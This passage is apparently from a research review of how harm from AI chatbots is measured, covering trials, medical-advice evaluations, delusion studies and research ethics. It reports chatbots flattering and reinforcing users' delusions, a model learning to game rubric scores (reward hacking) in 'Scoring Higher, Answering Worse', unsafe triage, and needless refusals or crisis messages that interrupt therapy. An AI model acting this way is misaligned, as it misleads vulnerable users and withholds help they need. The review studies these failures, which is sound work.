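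These results call for caution because participants knew they had given up chatbots and may have expected to feel more sociable. All the social outcomes were self-reported. Everyone had agreed to abstain for $40 a week, which would exclude people unwilling or unable to go two weeks without a chatbot, the group a study of dependence most needs. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16, but by then only 66% of the control group was still responding, compared with 76% of the two-week group.

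If time with a chatbot makes people lonely, the heaviest users should benefit most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this in the trial (a coefficient of 0.002), although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. This is only weak evidence against a causal reading of the MIT and OpenAI correlation between heavy use and loneliness, because the uncertainty in the coefficient is about 0.09 either way, nearly as large as the average benefit of stopping, and participants estimated their own hours.

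Smaller studies of abstinence can describe what people miss. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), 11 frequent users in South Korea went without language models and wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, for a total of 200 entries. Without a comparison group, such a study can suggest outcomes for a trial to measure but can't estimate an effect.

### Adverse events in trials of therapy chatbots

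Trials of chatbots that offer treatment use safety rules from drug trials. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused it, so a broken ankle counts. An event is serious if it is fatal or life-threatening, requires a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability. Investigators log each event, judge how likely the treatment is to have caused it, and report serious ones to the ethics committee.

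These rules work for an overdose, but not so well for the harms that people report from chatbots. Someone who has grown more certain that the neighbours are spying on them, or who has stopped phoning their sister, hasn't had a medical event that they would think to mention. Researchers will catch such changes only if they ask about them on a schedule. They can also count everyone whose depression score has risen by more than a preset amount, which identifies people who got worse even when the group's average improved.

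Staff can also read the conversations. In the 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, researchers monitored messages and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or the chatbot had given a poor reply. This protects participants and uncovers problems that nobody would have reported, but it also creates two difficulties for measurement.

The control group was on a waiting list and had no chatbot conversations for staff to read. If staff find suicidal thoughts in five people's messages and in nobody on the waiting list, the difference may only reflect that staff had no messages to check in the control group. A fair comparison requires asking both groups the same questions at the same times. Staff supervision also makes the chatbot safer than it would be for someone using it alone, so a low rate of harm in the trial may not carry over to the product.

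A small trial with no serious events cannot rule out a rate of harm that would affect many users. If 100 people use a chatbot and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Among a million users, that would be about 30,000 people.

### Why the outcomes are mild

The same arithmetic explains why trials measure loneliness and not psychosis. Suppose that 0.1% of people would have a severe episode during a trial anyway, and that a chatbot doubles this to 0.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs:

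n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500. Even at that size, the expected number of episodes is only about 24 in one group and 47 in the other. With 1,000 people in each group, the expected numbers are one and two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

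| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations on a questionnaire | 390 |
| 0.1 standard deviations on a questionnaire | 1,570 |
| Severe outcome rising from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| Severe outcome rising from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Severe outcome rising from 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

(Measuring each person several times reduces the numbers for questionnaires, which is how Zhao and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.1 with just over 300 people in a group.)

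These are the numbers of people who must finish the trial. If people dropped out as often as they did in the MIT and OpenAI trial, a trial that needed 23,500 people in each group would have to recruit about 122,000 in all. It would also have to last longer than four weeks, because the illness may take months to develop and even longer to diagnose.

Besides size, ethics is an obstacle, because no ethics committee would approve a trial meant to induce psychosis. Committees would be more willing to approve a test of something protective, such as a chatbot version that suggests a break after two hours. A fall in harm would be just as good evidence of causation. Chatbot companies have enough users for such a trial, but Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in, and the people who opt in may not be the ones at risk. The company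 would also need to find out which participants ended up in hospital.

A smaller trial could recruit people whose risk is already high. Clinics for early psychosis could offer half of their patients help with limiting chatbot use and give the other half ordinary care. If 2% of patients would otherwise have a given severe outcome and the help halved that rate, 2,300 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference. This is still a large trial for psychiatry, but many clinics could run it together, and it wouldn't require exposing anyone to a suspected cause of harm.

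### Whether mild outcomes predict severe ones

Medical researchers often measure a milder or earlier outcome in place of the one they care about. This is reasonable when changing the measured outcome also changes the other, but a correlation between them isn't enough. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but a large randomised trial then found that patients taking them died more often than patients taking a placebo.

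Nobody has shown that the outcomes measured in chatbot trials can be used to predict psychosis, suicide or lasting dependence. The trials give some reason to doubt it, since even their milder outcomes don't change together. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment rose while depression and loneliness did not change. When people gave up AI, they became less lonely but no happier. If attachment doesn't predict a change in ordinary low mood over a month, it would be rash to use a difference of a few points in attachment to predict hospital admissions.

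A month may be too short for one to lead to the other. As with the surveys of depression, a few people could be badly affected even if the average change is small.

For delusions, the most relevant outcome is probably how sure people are that they are right, which Cheng and colleagues measured and which the proposed feedback loop would increase. A longer trial could measure this certainty every week. To find out whether changes in certainty matter clinically, researchers would have to follow a much larger group, with their consent, through health records for some years.

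### Natural experiments

Sometimes a company or a regulator changes a chatbot for reasons that have nothing to do with any particular user's health. Researchers can treat such a change as if it were a trial, provided that some people weren't affected by it. They compare the change in the affected group with the change in the others over the same period:

estimated effect = change among those affected − change among those not affected

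A well-known example comes from Facebook, which opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared students' mental health before and after Facebook arrived, using colleges that didn't yet have it to estimate what would have happened anyway. It concluded that Facebook's arrival had worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Individual students didn't decide when their college got access, so the estimate avoids the problem that unhappy students may use Facebook more.

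Comparing colleges that got Facebook early with those that got it late assumes that, without Facebook, students' mental health at both would have followed parallel paths. This is uncertain because Facebook went to selective colleges first, and their students might have been growing more anxious for other reasons. Researchers can check whether the paths were parallel before Facebook arrived, but not whether they would have stayed parallel. The comparison also assumes that nothing else affecting mental health arrived at the same colleges at the same time, that students without access weren't much affected by those who had it, and that students' answers meant the same thing before and after Facebook arrived.

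Chatbots offer three kinds of event to study, and each strains these assumptions somewhere.

Model updates are the most promising natural experiments, because they change what a chatbot says without changing people's access to it. One example is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Suppose, using invented figures, that new episodes of psychosis had then risen from 2.0 to 2.6 per 10,000 ChatGPT users, and from 2.0 to 2.4 per 10,000 users of other chatbots. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of 0.2 per 10,000. But this estimate would include any effect of the memory feature that ChatGPT gained that month. A few days is also a short exposure for delusions that usually grow over weeks, and health records would have to show which chatbot each patient used.

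When a company withdraws a chatbot or a feature, researchers learn about the effect of losing it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes interviews and other research with users of Replika, some of whom felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed how their companions behaved. These accounts aren't a natural experiment because they have no comparison group. A comparison group would give a better estimate of the distress the change caused, but it wouldn't show whether having a companion had left those users better or worse off, since people can grieve the loss of something that was harming them.

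Outages are the interruptions closest to random, since servers usually fail for reasons unrelated to how users feel. Researchers could compare calls to crisis lines during an outage with calls at the same hour in other weeks. But most outages last only a few hours, and people can switch to another chatbot. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks while it stayed available in the rest of Europe. This would have allowed a comparison between countries, but Italians could get around the block with software that hid their location, and far fewer people then used chatbots for company or comfort.

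## Measuring harm from medical advice

Trials of chatbots mostly measure changes that build up over weeks, such as loneliness. Bad medical advice can physically injure someone after a single reply, and a questionnaire about mood wouldn't detect the injury.

Medical advice causes injury only when it leads someone to take something harmful or go without care they need. A user may ignore a wrong answer or check it with a pharmacist, and can still come to harm by misunderstanding a correct one. Researchers have therefore measured the quality of answers, the decisions people make after reading them and, much more rarely, what happens to people's health.

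### Doctors' ratings of chatbot answers

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025, later published in npj Digital Medicine), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 questions to four public chatbots. The questions came from common web searches, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Fifteen physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

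An answer was "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified physician in that specialty would write, for example because it contained false information, left out information, or failed to ask about the patient's history. It was also "unsafe" if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

The share of problematic answers was 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama. Almost all the Llama answers came from version 3.1. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o, with Llama at 13.1%. The team collected nearly all the answers between September and December 2024, so these models are about two years old and several generations behind current ones.

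A single physician rated all four chatbots' answers to each question. This keeps the comparison between chatbots fair, but a stricter panel would have produced higher failure rates for all of them. The physicians didn't rate any answers written by doctors, so nobody knows how often a doctor's written reply would fail the same test.

Draelos and colleagues calculate that the 43 million Americans who ask chatbots medical questions each month would receive over two million unsafe answers even if only 5% of answers were unsafe. This estimate assumes that people's questions resemble the 222 in the study, which the team chose because they seek advice and so carry the most risk. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), about 9,000 people in Nepal asked 14,000 questions during organised workshops, and only 0.32% of the answers were unsafe.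 The rates could differ because of the questions, the system or the raters' standards, so neither applies to chatbot users in general.

Newer models still make dangerous mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of its 50 answers to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, raters judged 28 of 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain unsafe or potentially unsafe, six of them to a major degree. These results can't establish how much chatbots have improved since 2024, because the questions and definitions differ from those of Draelos and colleagues.

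Users may not notice which answers are dangerous. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians gave three chatbots clearly different ratings for accuracy and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably. The panels were small, but the result is a reason not to rely on patient satisfaction to measure safety.

### How the form of an answer changes its score

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*) tested how well ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, performs triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. They wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms, and made the tool choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health recommended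 seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

That figure comes from two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool made no such error in 128 answers.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same four emergency cases. With the original instructions, 17% of answers were not urgent enough. When the models replied freely to a message written as a patient might write it, 50% were not urgent enough. But all of those insufficiently urgent free replies advised getting care the same day, which the scorers had to place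 in the 24-to-48-hour category.

In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could use its own words, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a lettered option. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often such tools fail in an emergency. The retest still doesn't show that the tools are safe, since someone whose inhaler has stopped working could deteriorate while waiting for an afternoon appointment.

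Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a failure that can be detected without interpreting prose. In their test case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions of the case, but in none of them after the team added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

### What people do with the answers: the Oxford trial

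These studies rated chatbots' answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the decisions that members of the public made after talking to a chatbot. An earlier version was called *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

The team gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The team randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

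| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbot's side of a conversation with a participant | 66 to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% for every model |

More than half of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions participants then listed were correct. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

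The earlier loss occurred partly because participants left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. The chatbots also made errors. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbots told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

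The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which matters more for safety. The chatbots alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, while participants chose correctly about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot. So the trial is evidence that these chatbots didn't help people decide when to seek care, but not that they made those decisions worse.

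The study is also strong evidence against using a model's test score to measure its users' safety. For some scenarios, a model scored over 80% on related medical exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Replacing the participants with language models didn't solve the problem. These simulated users chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, and their accuracy across scenarios was only weakly related to that of real users.

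The participants weren't ill. Someone in pain may describe their symptoms more fully than someone working from a written scenario, or may panic and leave out more. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues for testing how well models ask questions, citing a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

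The closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford trial with a newer model is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a preprint expanded in 2026. It randomised whether 101 American physicians could use GPT-5.4 on difficult cases. Unlike in the Oxford trial, access to the chatbot improved their plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Even with a better model and medical expertise, they often left out good recommendations that the chatbot had given them.

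### Combining severity, likelihood and benefit

Physicians in the study by Draelos and colleagues objected to an answer that suggested water for a constipated baby, which can kill a young infant. They also objected to one about a child who had swallowed a penny, because it didn't check that the object really was a penny and not a button battery. The worst outcome in both cases is a child's death, but it is probably much less likely in the second. A harm rating should reflect that difference:

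expected harm = sum of (likelihood of each outcome × severity of that outcome)

Another of their questions was "How do I know if it's heartburn?" The physician considered GPT-4o's list of heartburn signs falsely reassuring, since a heart attack can feel similar. Suppose 1,000 people ask this and ten of them are having a heart attack. The figures below are invented, with delayed treatment for a heart attack weighted as 100 times as bad as a needless emergency visit.

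| | No chatbot | Reassuring answer | Answer that leads with warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks with delayed care | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Needless emergency visits | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Total harm | 5 × 100 + 40 = 540 | 7 × 100 + 20 = 720 | 2 × 100 + 80 = 280 |

The reassuring answer has only a 0.7% chance of delaying treatment for a heart attack, but such a delay is so severe that it accounts for most of the total harm. Compared with no chatbot, the reassuring answer adds 180 points of harm, while the answer with warning signs reduces harm by 260 points. Someone who counted only the harm done by the answer with warning signs would include its 40 extra visits but miss the three people who got treatment in time.

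The result also depends on the weights. If delayed treatment for a heart attack counted as only ten times as bad as a needless visit, the totals would be 90, 90 and 100, and the cautious answer would score worst. That ratio may be far too low for heart attacks, but needless visits also do harm. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a triage test, cites research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes for other patients.

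Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each possible action in 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists. The ratings ran from 1 to 9, based on whether the action's expected benefit outweighed its expected harm. A doctor should recommend anything rated 7 or more and avoid anything rated 3 or less. The severity of an error depends on the rating's distance from 5, so leaving out an action rated 9 and recommending one rated 1 both count as severe. For a simple urinary infection, the good actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, and the bad ones include opioids.

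The main models and clinical tools tested made errors with potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Checking only for dangerous statements would have missed most of these errors. However, the strict scoring program often counted advice as missing if the model had only implied it.

Recommending nothing would have carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model did. Doing better than this is only weak evidence that the models are useful, because people without a chatbot would usually turn to a doctor or a search engine. The cases also came from doctors, so the percentages don't apply to patients' questions. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes replacing physicians with a panel of judge models, which would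 be much cheaper but would need the same checks as any other judge model.

### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

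A hospital patient explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, over 200 times the upper limit of normal. He improved over three weeks with fluids and an antipsychotic, and was still well without the drug two weeks after discharge.

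The blood test and the man's recovery leave little doubt that bromide poisoned him. ChatGPT's role is much less certain, because the doctors never saw the conversation. He said he had read that bromide could replace chloride, and the doctors suspect that ChatGPT's reply was about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. Nobody knows whether the man got the same answer, or whether he would have found bromide through a web search without ChatGPT.

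Researchers counting AI-associated delusions could also misclassify this case. A search of health records for psychosis and "ChatGPT" would find this man, although a chemical caused his delusions and there is no sign that the chatbot ever agreed with them.

### Following people after the conversation

Delayed care leaves less evidence than poisoning because no blood test can show how much sooner the patient would otherwise have sought help. Draelos and colleagues, for example, mention an elderly man who received false reassurance from ChatGPT during a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke.

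Surveys suggest that chatbots affect whether people see a doctor. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025 and estimated that about 14 million had skipped a visit after using AI. Some of those visits would have been unnecessary, so the estimate is not a count of injuries. According to FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions*, 22% in the same survey believed AI had helped them identify a problem sooner. Nobody checked these answers against medical records, so the survey can't establish whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

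A poll reported in Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a clinician, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. The figures don't separate people who needed a clinician from those who didn't.

Usage logs provide slightly more direct evidence of users' decisions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions completed in 2025 with Symptomate, a public symptom checker. The logs record the recommended level of care and what users said they intended to do next, but not whether they did it.

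Researchers studying outcomes could ask people what they planned to do before they saw the chatbot's reply, ask again afterwards, and then, with their consent, check their medical records a month later. Doctors who hadn't seen the chatbot's advice would judge how urgently each person had needed care. That would identify who waited too long because of a reply and who sought care sooner because of one. Asking patients about chatbots when they arrive at emergency departments would cost less, but it would miss anyone who stayed at home because of a chatbot's advice and never came in.

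## How alignment, clinical and ethics expertise are combined

Studies that link people's chatbot conversations to their medical records need computer scientists to process the conversations, clinicians to judge how ill someone is, and people with ethics expertise to decide what researchers may fairly ask of a patient. The AI Psychological Research Coalition, which held its first conference in October 2026, put academics in working groups with campaigners, policy specialists and funders, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026).

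### From donated logs to a test for new models

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led study of 19 people's logs, brought together a psychiatrist, professors of psychology and human-computer interaction, computer scientists and AI policy researchers. Many of them then built DelusionEval, which uses the logs to test other models.

| Step | Work | Who does it |
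|---|---|---|
| Find donors | Advertise a survey, contact people who have reported harm | Researchers, the Human Line Project, journalists |
| Approve the study | Review consent and privacy | University ethics board |
| Define the behaviours | Read logs, draft codes, compare them with psychiatric scales | Five researchers, with guidance from the psychiatrist |
| Label the messages | Write the software, check a sample by hand | Three researchers for the software, seven for the checks |
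| Build the test | Choose stretches of conversation, remove identifying details | Eight researchers |
| Change a model | Retrain it or alter its instructions | The model's developer |

A psychiatrist's knowledge matters most when the team defines the behaviours it will measure. A computer scientist might take a user's message "I've barely slept and I've never felt better" as good news, while a clinician would consider mania.

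Alignment researchers can then look for the reason a model misbehaves. One Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and Moore and colleagues found that this reasoning often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing or role-play. In one case, the reasoning was that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story. This suggests a fault in how the model classifies conversations as fiction, which a developer could fix. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced a reply, so confirming the fault would require changing the training and running the test again.

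Moore and colleagues don't report that any developer has changed a model because of DelusionEval. OpenAI did retrain a model in October 2025 using its own definitions of harm, but outsiders couldn't examine the conversations behind those definitions.

The log study does not describe anyone on its team as an ethicist or as having been through a delusional episode. An ethics board reviewed the study, and the researchers decided which behaviours were potentially harmful. At King's College London, people with direct experience had more influence on what counted as harmful. The Human Line Project had already written its form and collected the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed. The form lists harms including divorce, arrest and the loss of a job, a home or custody of a child. A psychiatric symptom scale would miss most of these.

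The project removed names and contact details before sharing the accounts. Its chief executive, a co-author, prepared the data and commented on the paper, but the King's researchers coded and analysed the accounts independently. The project received no fee, and no payment depended on the findings. These safeguards are useful because a support group for people harmed by chatbots might be inclined to find harm.

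People with lived experience can also help design a chatbot from the start. In *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, they worked with psychologists on a chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. One psychologist doubted that validation from a chatbot could equal another person's company. A participant with lived experience thought that openness could motivate users to seek more help.

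### Judging a reply or judging a person

Scoring single replies is practical for developers because training adjusts a model over a huge number of replies and requires scores that are cheap and immediate. A psychiatrist's opinion after six weeks of appointments is too slow and expensive for this purpose.

The two approaches can give opposite results for the same conversation. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* describes a person who first says that self-harm is the only way to stop their thoughts, then gradually names alternatives. A filter that checks one exchange at a time might flag this conversation even though it is going in a good direction. The same filter could pass a conversation that moves gradually from small talk to methods of self-harm.

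In their article on testing whole conversations, Morrin and colleagues add that the psychiatric patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They also question hard refusals, in which a chatbot abruptly stops engaging once suicide comes up. A test for harmful text would count such a refusal as safe, but psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends early tend to do worse, and callers to crisis lines often improve during the call. Because this evidence comes from human helpers, it doesn't show that chatbot refusals do harm, but it is a reason to test them.

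Developers have begun to test longer conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. These tests measured only the chatbot's replies, not their effects on users. The August version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

### Safe-sounding replies that interrupt therapy

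In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress until they learn they can bear it. A therapist who soothes them too soon may reinforce their habit of avoiding the memory. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots make this mistake.

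The team took 250 moments from synthetic therapy conversations and had four models write the next reply. Three other models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) scored the replies from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including the three below. The "distress" column covers 57 scenes, and the "near-crisis" columns cover 175 scenes in which the patient seemed to be deteriorating.

| Model | Acknowledges distress (near-crisis) | Suits the therapy (distress) | Suits the therapy (near-crisis) | Follows the protocol (near-crisis) |
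|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Nearly every reply was sympathetic, but many interrupted the treatment. In one scene, a patient shakes while reliving a car crash. The reference answer is a request for a distress rating, but Qwen told the patient they were safe and started a breathing exercise. Gemini sometimes responded to a memory as if it were a current emergency, and told a patient who was recalling a hostage-taking to follow the authorities' instructions. The judges flagged out-of-place crisis resources 274 times, but only twice in Sonnet's replies.

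Suitability fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for three of the four models when patients were at imminent risk. This is the paper's most dramatic result, but it comes from only six scenes, and two of the paper's tables give different figures for Sonnet, 0.72 and 0.33. The results from the 175 near-crisis scenes are more reliable.

A second experiment used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the model had to challenge an unhelpful thought and offer a more balanced one. All four models did well, scoring 0.93 to 0.96 overall. The team then added statements such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 exercises on everyday subjects like housework and sleep. GPT-OSS-20B completed 71% of these, down from 92%. Sonnet's score for avoiding unnecessary safety messages fell from 0.99 to 0.61, because it often did the exercise and then checked on the person's safety.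 Many therapists would do the same if a client mentioned self-harm, so it is debatable whether this was a failure.

The title also goes further than the evidence. Suhas and colleagues compared four finished models, but attributing the failures to safety training would require comparing the same model with and without it. The differences between models don't support that explanation either, since Qwen and Gemini often interrupted exposure but hardly changed in the second experiment, while Sonnet did the opposite. No human clinician scored the replies, and the AI judges disagreed widely. Opus gave an average suitability score of 0.52, while GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. The judges agreed no more often than expected by chance on false reassurance, one of the failures the paper highlights.

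The clinical concern is still reasonable, because advice that suits a stranger in danger can spoil a therapy exercise. A general-purpose chatbot may not be able to tell the two situations apart, and mistaking a real emergency for an exercise would usually be the worse error, so caution makes sense for ChatGPT. A product built for exposure therapy is used in a known context, so it needs a different test.

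### When a score becomes a training target

Developers can also train a model on a test's scoring rules. A measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this can happen in medicine.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several replies to each question, a judge model checked them against a list of criteria, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. Each reply's reward was roughly:

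reward = points for the criteria it meets / total points available

The model's score on this kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physician-written criteria that the training hadn't used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judge models that compared replies without a rubric also rated the untrained model's replies better.

When a rubric adds up points, a reply can miss a vital criterion and still score well by meeting easier ones. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and one is telling the user to call an ambulance, a reply that meets only the other nine scores 90%, while a reply that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 10%. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to get care shouldn't be buried in text.

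Shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore the physicians' score, so length wasn't the main problem. Grouping the same criteria and awarding points only when a reply met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also cancels a group's points for serious faults such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model. As another remedy, *RubricArmor* (2026) describes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step so that the model can't learn a fixed list.

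The experiment involved small models, general medicine and AI judges, so the effect may be smaller or larger in conversations about mental health, but it could easily occur there too. A model that earns points for mentioning a crisis line might learn to mention one in every reply, including to a patient in the middle of exposure therapy. To detect this, developers would need to keep some clinicians' criteria out of training and check whether users fare better.

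### Consent, privacy and the duty to act

Suhas and colleagues argue that researchers can't expose people in distress to a possibly unsafe chatbot just to test it. They recommend testing on synthetic conversations first, as drug developers test on cells before people. Live studies often exclude people at the highest risk to protect them. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, which excluded people with suicidal thoughts, 8% of participants triggered at least one automatic alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none met the preset threshold for a phone call. This is reassuring for similar users, but it doesn't show how well the system would work for the people the study excluded.

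Valid consent requires the ability to understand and weigh what one is agreeing to, and psychosis or mania can impair that ability while leaving someone eager to take part. Two of the 19 people in the Stanford-led log study felt a need to share their supposed discoveries with authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. For someone who feels that need, donating a log to a university could be part of the delusion. Researchers could ask for consent again after the person recovers, if they can still reach them.

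Sometimes people don't get to decide whether their experiences are studied. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so somebody else must have supplied the log. The King's study includes 90 accounts that relatives, partners and others wrote about someone else.

Donated logs also contain details about relatives, colleagues and former partners who hadn't consented. For DelusionEval, software replaced names and other identifiers with invented ones, and eight researchers then checked for any it had missed. Moore and colleagues kept the longer histories private because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details from so much text. They say in one place that the shorter extracts are available under a data use agreement, but in another that they aren't releasing the data. A relative might still recognise a story without names, particularly if it has been in the news.

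Removing contact details protects privacy but can prevent anyone from helping. Thirty of the 185 accounts in the King's study described ongoing symptoms, and the researchers had no way to reach the people affected. The ethics statements of the two Stanford-led papers cover ethics board approval, the removal of identifying details and researchers' training, but not what a researcher should do on reading that a living donor intends to die.

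Whether that researcher must act depends on local law, their profession and what they promised the donor. A team could decide this before collecting any logs, explain it on the consent form, read the most recent messages first and have a clinician available. The team would then have to keep donors' contact details, and some people at high risk might not donate for fear of being hospitalized against their will.

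### Protecting people from something they value

Some users don't want protection from a chatbot they rely on. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to 2023 and lists benefits for people who live in remote areas, are on waiting lists or are uncomfortable with in-person therapy. Its ethical concerns include respect for users' autonomy and the risk of involuntary intervention. A housebound person who always needs the chatbot to be available would score high on a dependence scale, even if they had no friendships for it to displace. Taking it away could leave them with nobody to talk to.

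Clinicians reply that users may be poor judges of their own condition. Relatives in the King's study reported loss of insight far more often than users did, and someone experiencing a delusion may believe the chatbot has helped them enormously. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports on a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, 88% of whom were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight. One worried that people turn to AI because it feels "safer" and then become more isolated. These practitioners mostly meet people who have sought help, so they may see few contented users.

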